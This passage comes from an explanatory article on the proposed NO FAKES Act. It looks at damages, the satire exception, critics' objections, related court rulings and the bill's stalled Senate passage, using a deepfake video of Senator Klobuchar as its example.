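If Klobuchar sued and won, the minimum damages would depend on whom she had sued:

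| Defendant | Minimum damages for one video |
|---|---|
| An individual who posted it | $5,000 |
| An organization that isn't an online platform | $25,000 |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures | $25,000 |
| A platform that made no such effort | $5,000 for each display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 |

At $5,000 per display or copy, a platform would reach the $750,000 cap at the 150th. The bill doesn't define "display". If each view counted as one, and after the notice the video still drew a million views a day, a platform would reach the cap in about 13 seconds. If only separate posts of the video counted, it could take much longer.

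It is uncertain which rate X would pay for refusing to remove the clip. A platform that registered an agent, processed notices and made one bad decision could argue that it had made a good-faith effort and owed $25,000, but one that routinely ignored notices could not. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believed that a video wasn't a digital replica would owe only actual damages, but the bill has no similar rule for one that reasonably but wrongly believed that a replica was satire.

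Klobuchar could instead recover her actual damages plus any profits the defendant had made from the video, if the total exceeded the minimum. Her losses would be hard to measure because the video hurt her reputation rather than her income, and an anonymous poster may have earned very little from it, so the minimum is the more likely award against an individual. Legal fees could easily exceed that amount. A losing defendant would have to pay Klobuchar's fees, but she would have to pay a winning defendant's only if the court found that she had sued in bad faith. The court could add punitive damages if the poster had acted with malice or knowingly broken the law.

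Telling viewers that the video was AI-made would not be a defense for the poster or the platform. After a valid notice, neither Meta's label nor a Community Note on X would satisfy the bill, but TikTok's removal of the video would.

All of this applies only if the video falls outside the bill's exceptions. One exception covers replicas used in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". If a court applied it to this clip, neither the poster nor the platforms would owe Klobuchar anything.

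## Satire or deception: the objections and the replies

Klobuchar's critics think a court would have to protect the video. Techdirt called it "obviously fake, obviously satirical, and obviously protected by the First Amendment". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put it in the same tradition as *Saturday Night Live* and The Onion. Neither thinks the clip is good, but the First Amendment protects political mockery even when it is crude.

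Both also use the op-ed as evidence against the bill. Klobuchar promises exceptions for protected speech, but they think the video she uses to show why people need the bill is itself protected speech. They argue that if a cosponsor reads the satire exception so narrowly, satirists can't expect much from it. This is persuasive as a prediction, because most removal notices will come from the people in the videos, and many of them will feel as she does. It is weaker as a reading of the bill, because a judge would interpret the text and give little weight to one senator's newspaper article.

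Techdirt also objects that the NO FAKES Act would give President Trump the same right to demand removals as anyone else. It notes that he has promised to use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against criticism of himself.

Klobuchar argues that the video looked and sounded real, that some viewers believed it, and that the bill does not restrict protected speech. She wrote that she would like to think most people could tell the video was fake.

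### How many people believed it?

Nobody knows how many people believed the Klobuchar clip was real. Klobuchar gave no figure, and no one appears to have surveyed viewers or counted the replies that took it seriously. The nearest evidence is that Chris Cuomo believed a similar fake of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Techdirt tells that story to praise Ocasio-Cortez, who told Cuomo to "use your critical thinking skills" and asked for no new law. But the story also weakens Techdirt's claim that no one with any sense would believe such a video, since Cuomo has spent his career in news. Still, one careless newscaster's reaction to a different clip is poor evidence of what an ordinary viewer would think of this one.

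The script gives some support to both the satire and the deception readings. It opens with a request for "representation", which a Democratic senator could plausibly make, and becomes absurd within a sentence or two. Anyone who listened to the end had plenty of reason to doubt it, but someone who scrolled away after a few seconds had much less. A clip with a million viewers would fool 20,000 people even if only one in fifty believed it.

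Gizmodo asked why a manipulated video would need a label if most people could tell it was fake. Klobuchar would presumably answer with her claim that deepfakes damage a person's reputation even among viewers who know they are fake. Cato replies that this would make all parody harmful. The objection is serious because a comedian who impersonates a senator also hopes the audience will think less of the senator, even though nobody believes the comedian is the senator. Reputational harm without deception can't distinguish a deepfake from ordinary satire, so her case for removal has to rest mainly on the viewers who were deceived.

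Answering the video in public also drew attention to it. Gizmodo observed that many more people would now learn that the clip existed, and found that users were posting it more on X after the op-ed. But the op-ed also led to national coverage reporting that the speech was fake, which three weeks of letters and calls had not done.

### Is it "bona fide" satire?

The satire exception in the U.S. Senate's reported text applies only if the use of a digital replica is "consistent with the public interest in bona fide" satire, parody, criticism, commentary or scholarship. The bill defines eight terms, but not "satire", "parody" or "bona fide". Lawyers generally use "bona fide" to mean genuine or in good faith. A judge could read "consistent with the public interest" as a separate test that satire has to pass, or as a reminder that the public has an interest in satire.

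The uploader would have a good case, because the clip ridicules a political party by exaggerating its supposed attitudes during a topical argument, which is a standard form of satire. It doesn't parody Klobuchar's remarks at the hearing, which were about data privacy. The NO FAKES Act protects both satire and parody, but the difference could matter in copyright law, where judges are more willing to excuse a parody that mocks the work it borrows from than a satire that borrows a work to mock something else.

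The uploader could also point out that the bill's exception for documentaries does not apply if a replica creates the false impression that a recording is authentic, while the satire exception has no such condition. A judge could conclude from this difference that Congress meant to protect satire even when it fools some people. The video's obscene language would not disqualify it, because the bill withdraws these exceptions only from replicas that depict sexually explicit conduct, and the video shows a woman talking at a hearing.

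Klobuchar would reply that "bona fide" must exclude something, most obviously a hoax. However funny the script is, someone who posts the clip as news and hopes viewers will believe it is real is deceiving them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 amendment supports her argument. The bill as introduced protected a replica "produced or used" for satire, but the amended text refers only to how someone used it. A person who passed the clip off as real could therefore no longer rely on the maker's intent to joke.

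A judge would probably still protect the copy of the video captioned "OK, WHO DID THIS?" The "BREAKING!!!" copies are harder to decide, because comedians also use fake news alerts and the judge would have to work out what an unknown poster meant by one.

The bill has a separate exception for news accounts in which the replica is the subject or is materially relevant to it. Techdirt put the clip in its article through a temporary hosting service, fearing that Klobuchar could get a permanent copy removed and its YouTube account banned. No federal law gave her that power at the time, and under the bill an article about the video would have a strong defense. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, objects that journalists would still need a lawyer to tell them whether a story counted as "bona fide" news and whether the clip was relevant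 enough. That is a greater worry for a reporter using the video as one example among many than for one writing about the video itself.

### Who decides, and when

Even a generous exception helps a satirist only if someone applies it. Under the bill, the person in the video is the first to consider whether the exception applies, followed by the platform. A judge considers it only if someone sues, and by then the video may have been offline for weeks.

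Most of the critics' case concerns this order of events. Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in internet law, published a long critique of the 2025 bill shortly before the op-ed appeared. In the passages Techdirt quotes, she argues that the bill leaves decisions about speech to "risk-averse private platforms" and predicts a flood of mistaken and fraudulent notices, including some from powerful people who want to suppress real but embarrassing pictures or videos clearly labeled as satire. FIRE warns that "one complaint can erase lawful speech". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls this a "heckler's veto", meaning that anyone who dislikes speech can get it silenced by complaining.

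A rough calculation supports them. Suppose X followed the bill's procedures, received a notice about the clip, and was 90% sure it was satire. If Klobuchar was certain to sue, leaving the clip up would carry a one-in-ten chance of owing at least $25,000, an expected cost of at least $2,500 before legal fees. Few single posts earn a platform that much. Removing the clip would cost almost nothing, because the bill has no penalty for taking down lawful satire. Many complainants would never sue, which lowers the expected cost, but a platform can't tell in advance which ones will.

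EFF gives a higher figure, writing that a platform that misjudges satire faces up to $750,000 per work. That is the cap for platforms that have made no good-faith effort to follow the procedures. The bill protects a platform that reasonably believes a video is real footage, but EFF is right that it does not protect one that honestly judges a video to be satire. A platform therefore takes less legal risk by keeping up an authentic video that a politician says is fake than by keeping up a satirical video about the politician.

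The sponsors have two answers to the risk of bad notices, and both are stronger in the 2026 bill than in the earlier version that critics addressed. The first is a penalty of at least $25,000 for a false notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which the bill imitates, also makes senders of false notices liable but sets no minimum sum, so an uploader who lost little money has little reason to sue.

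The $25,000 minimum and the duty to consider the exceptions should deter a celebrity's lawyers from sending thousands of automated complaints. They would do much less to deter a politician who sincerely believes a video is deceptive, as Klobuchar appears to believe of the one depicting her. If she considered the satire exception, honestly rejected it and sent a notice, she would owe nothing, even if a judge later decided that the clip was satire.

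The second answer is the counter-notification. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, announced that a committee had approved the bill, and a copy carried by Capitol Releases lists the new procedure among the revised bill's improvements. But the procedure is harder to use than the one in copyright law, which requires no notary and normally makes a platform restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Under the NO FAKES Act, the platform could refuse to restore it. For someone who mocks politicians anonymously, having to give the politician their name and address may be worse than losing the video.

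The changes did not satisfy the critics. In June 2026, EFF, FIRE, the American Civil Liberties Union and seven other groups urged the Judiciary Committee not to advance the revised bill. Writing for EFF in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) called the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

The groups also argue in their letter that the bill could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. A background actor who signs a release, or a user who clicks through a platform's terms of service, could give a company control of their face and voice for years. The bill normally limits a living person's license to ten years and requires it to describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. Those limits would probably defeat a vague clause in terms of service, but they wouldn't protect an actor who needs the job and agrees to a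 specific one.

One of FIRE's earlier objections applies much less to the 2026 bill. FIRE's article on the 2025 bill gave the hypothetical example of a fourth-grade teacher facing thousands of dollars in damages for showing the class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. The 2026 bill exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they are not seeking commercial advantage, which would protect most teachers but not political satirists.

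### What the courts have decided

The Supreme Court's main decision on parodies of public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). Hustler printed a fake liquor advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. In small print, the magazine told readers not to take it seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no one could reasonably have taken the ad as fact, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Court overturned that award without dissent. It held that a public figure cannot collect such damages for a publication like this one without proving that it contained a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility.

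*Hustler* strongly protects a parody that nobody would believe, which is how Techdirt and Cato regard the Klobuchar video. It gives much less protection to a fake that a reasonable viewer would take as a recording of real events. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Court held that an invented quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. A realistic video of a senator speaking is at least as convincing as a printed quotation. *Hustler* therefore doesn't settle the dispute over this clip, which still depends on whether a reasonable viewer would have believed it.

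FIRE and Cato say that existing laws, such as those against defamation and fraud, apply to AI-made speech. To win a defamation suit, Klobuchar would have to prove that viewers would reasonably take the words as hers and that the poster acted with actual malice. Showing that the poster knew she never said the words might not prove malice if the poster honestly expected everyone to get the joke. These requirements protect satirists well, but a suit would have been of little practical use to her. She doesn't know who made the video, Section 230 shields X from a defamation claim over its users' posts, and many courts require some evidence for a claim before unmasking an anonymous speaker. A judge would also be very unlikely to order the video's removal before the case ended.

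The NO FAKES Act would remove most of those obstacles, and with them much of the protection for speakers. Klobuchar would not have to prove that anyone believed the video or that it damaged her reputation. The sponsors can defend this by comparing the new right to the right of publicity, which in many states lets people control the commercial use of their identity. FIRE answers that states have traditionally limited that right to uses like advertising and merchandise, while the bill would extend it to noncommercial political speech.

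A federal judge has struck down two California laws on election deepfakes that followed a similar video. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign ad in which Kamala Harris's cloned voice described her as the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said that such a video should be illegal and signed the two laws that September. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election media and required parodies to carry a prominent label. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230.

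Cato is too confident in concluding that courts would almost certainly strike down the NO FAKES Act quickly as well. The ruling on AB 2655 would not help X, because the federal bill creates an intellectual property right and so falls outside Section 230. The ruling on AB 2839 is more relevant, but that law made satirists label their work, while the NO FAKES Act exempts satire with or without a label. A district judge's decision also doesn't bind other courts. Still, Mendez's reasoning would help a satirist argue that the First Amendment forbids a particular removal, even if the rest of the act survived.

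Since 2023, Klobuchar's home state of Minnesota has made it a crime to spread a deepfake in certain periods before an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The law therefore would not have covered a video about a jeans ad in July 2025. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued. The judge found that Kohls's labeled parodies were not at risk, because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. X filed its own challenge in April 2025.

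Under Minnesota's law, a fake that no one would believe is not a deepfake. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, has no such test in its definition of a digital replica. A video qualifies if the voice or face is highly realistic, even if the words are too ridiculous for anyone to believe, so its maker has to rely on an exception.

### The objection on the Senate floor

The free-speech dispute held up the bill on 30 September 2026, when Blackburn asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and Ted Cruz objected. A single objection blocks such a request. Raw Story, citing Politico, reported that Cruz argued the bill was not ready and might cover satire from outlets like The Onion, or AI images and videos of the kind Trump shares on social media.

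Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would be illegal offline. That is a good argument for covering scams, but it doesn't answer Cruz's question about satirical videos that aren't scams. Her cosponsor Chris Coons argued that the Senate had already done the necessary work through hearings, technical advice and committee revisions, and called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

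Free speech may not have been Cruz's only reason for objecting. He had supported the bill in committee, and he and Blackburn had been fighting since 2025 over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. An attempt to combine the NO FAKES Act with limits on state AI laws and new protections for children online had also failed. Cruz told Blackburn that he was happy to work with her on the bill, but he objected again on 17 November.

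Manatt judged the 2026 bill closer to enactment than in any earlier session. But the Senate and the House would have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it, before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce a new one.

Three of the four senators who introduced the 2025 version won't be in the Senate to introduce a new one. Klobuchar will become Minnesota's first woman governor after defeating the Republican Lisa Demuth (O'Bier, 2026, *Democrat Amy Klobuchar wins Minnesota governor’s race, becoming state’s first woman governor*). Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee and must resign from the Senate to take office (Associated Press, 2026, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*). Thom Tillis announced in June 2025 that he would not run for another term. Coons,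 the fourth, found other Republican cosponsors for the 2026 bill, including Katie Britt of Alabama and James Lankford of Oklahoma, so a new version could still have support from both parties.
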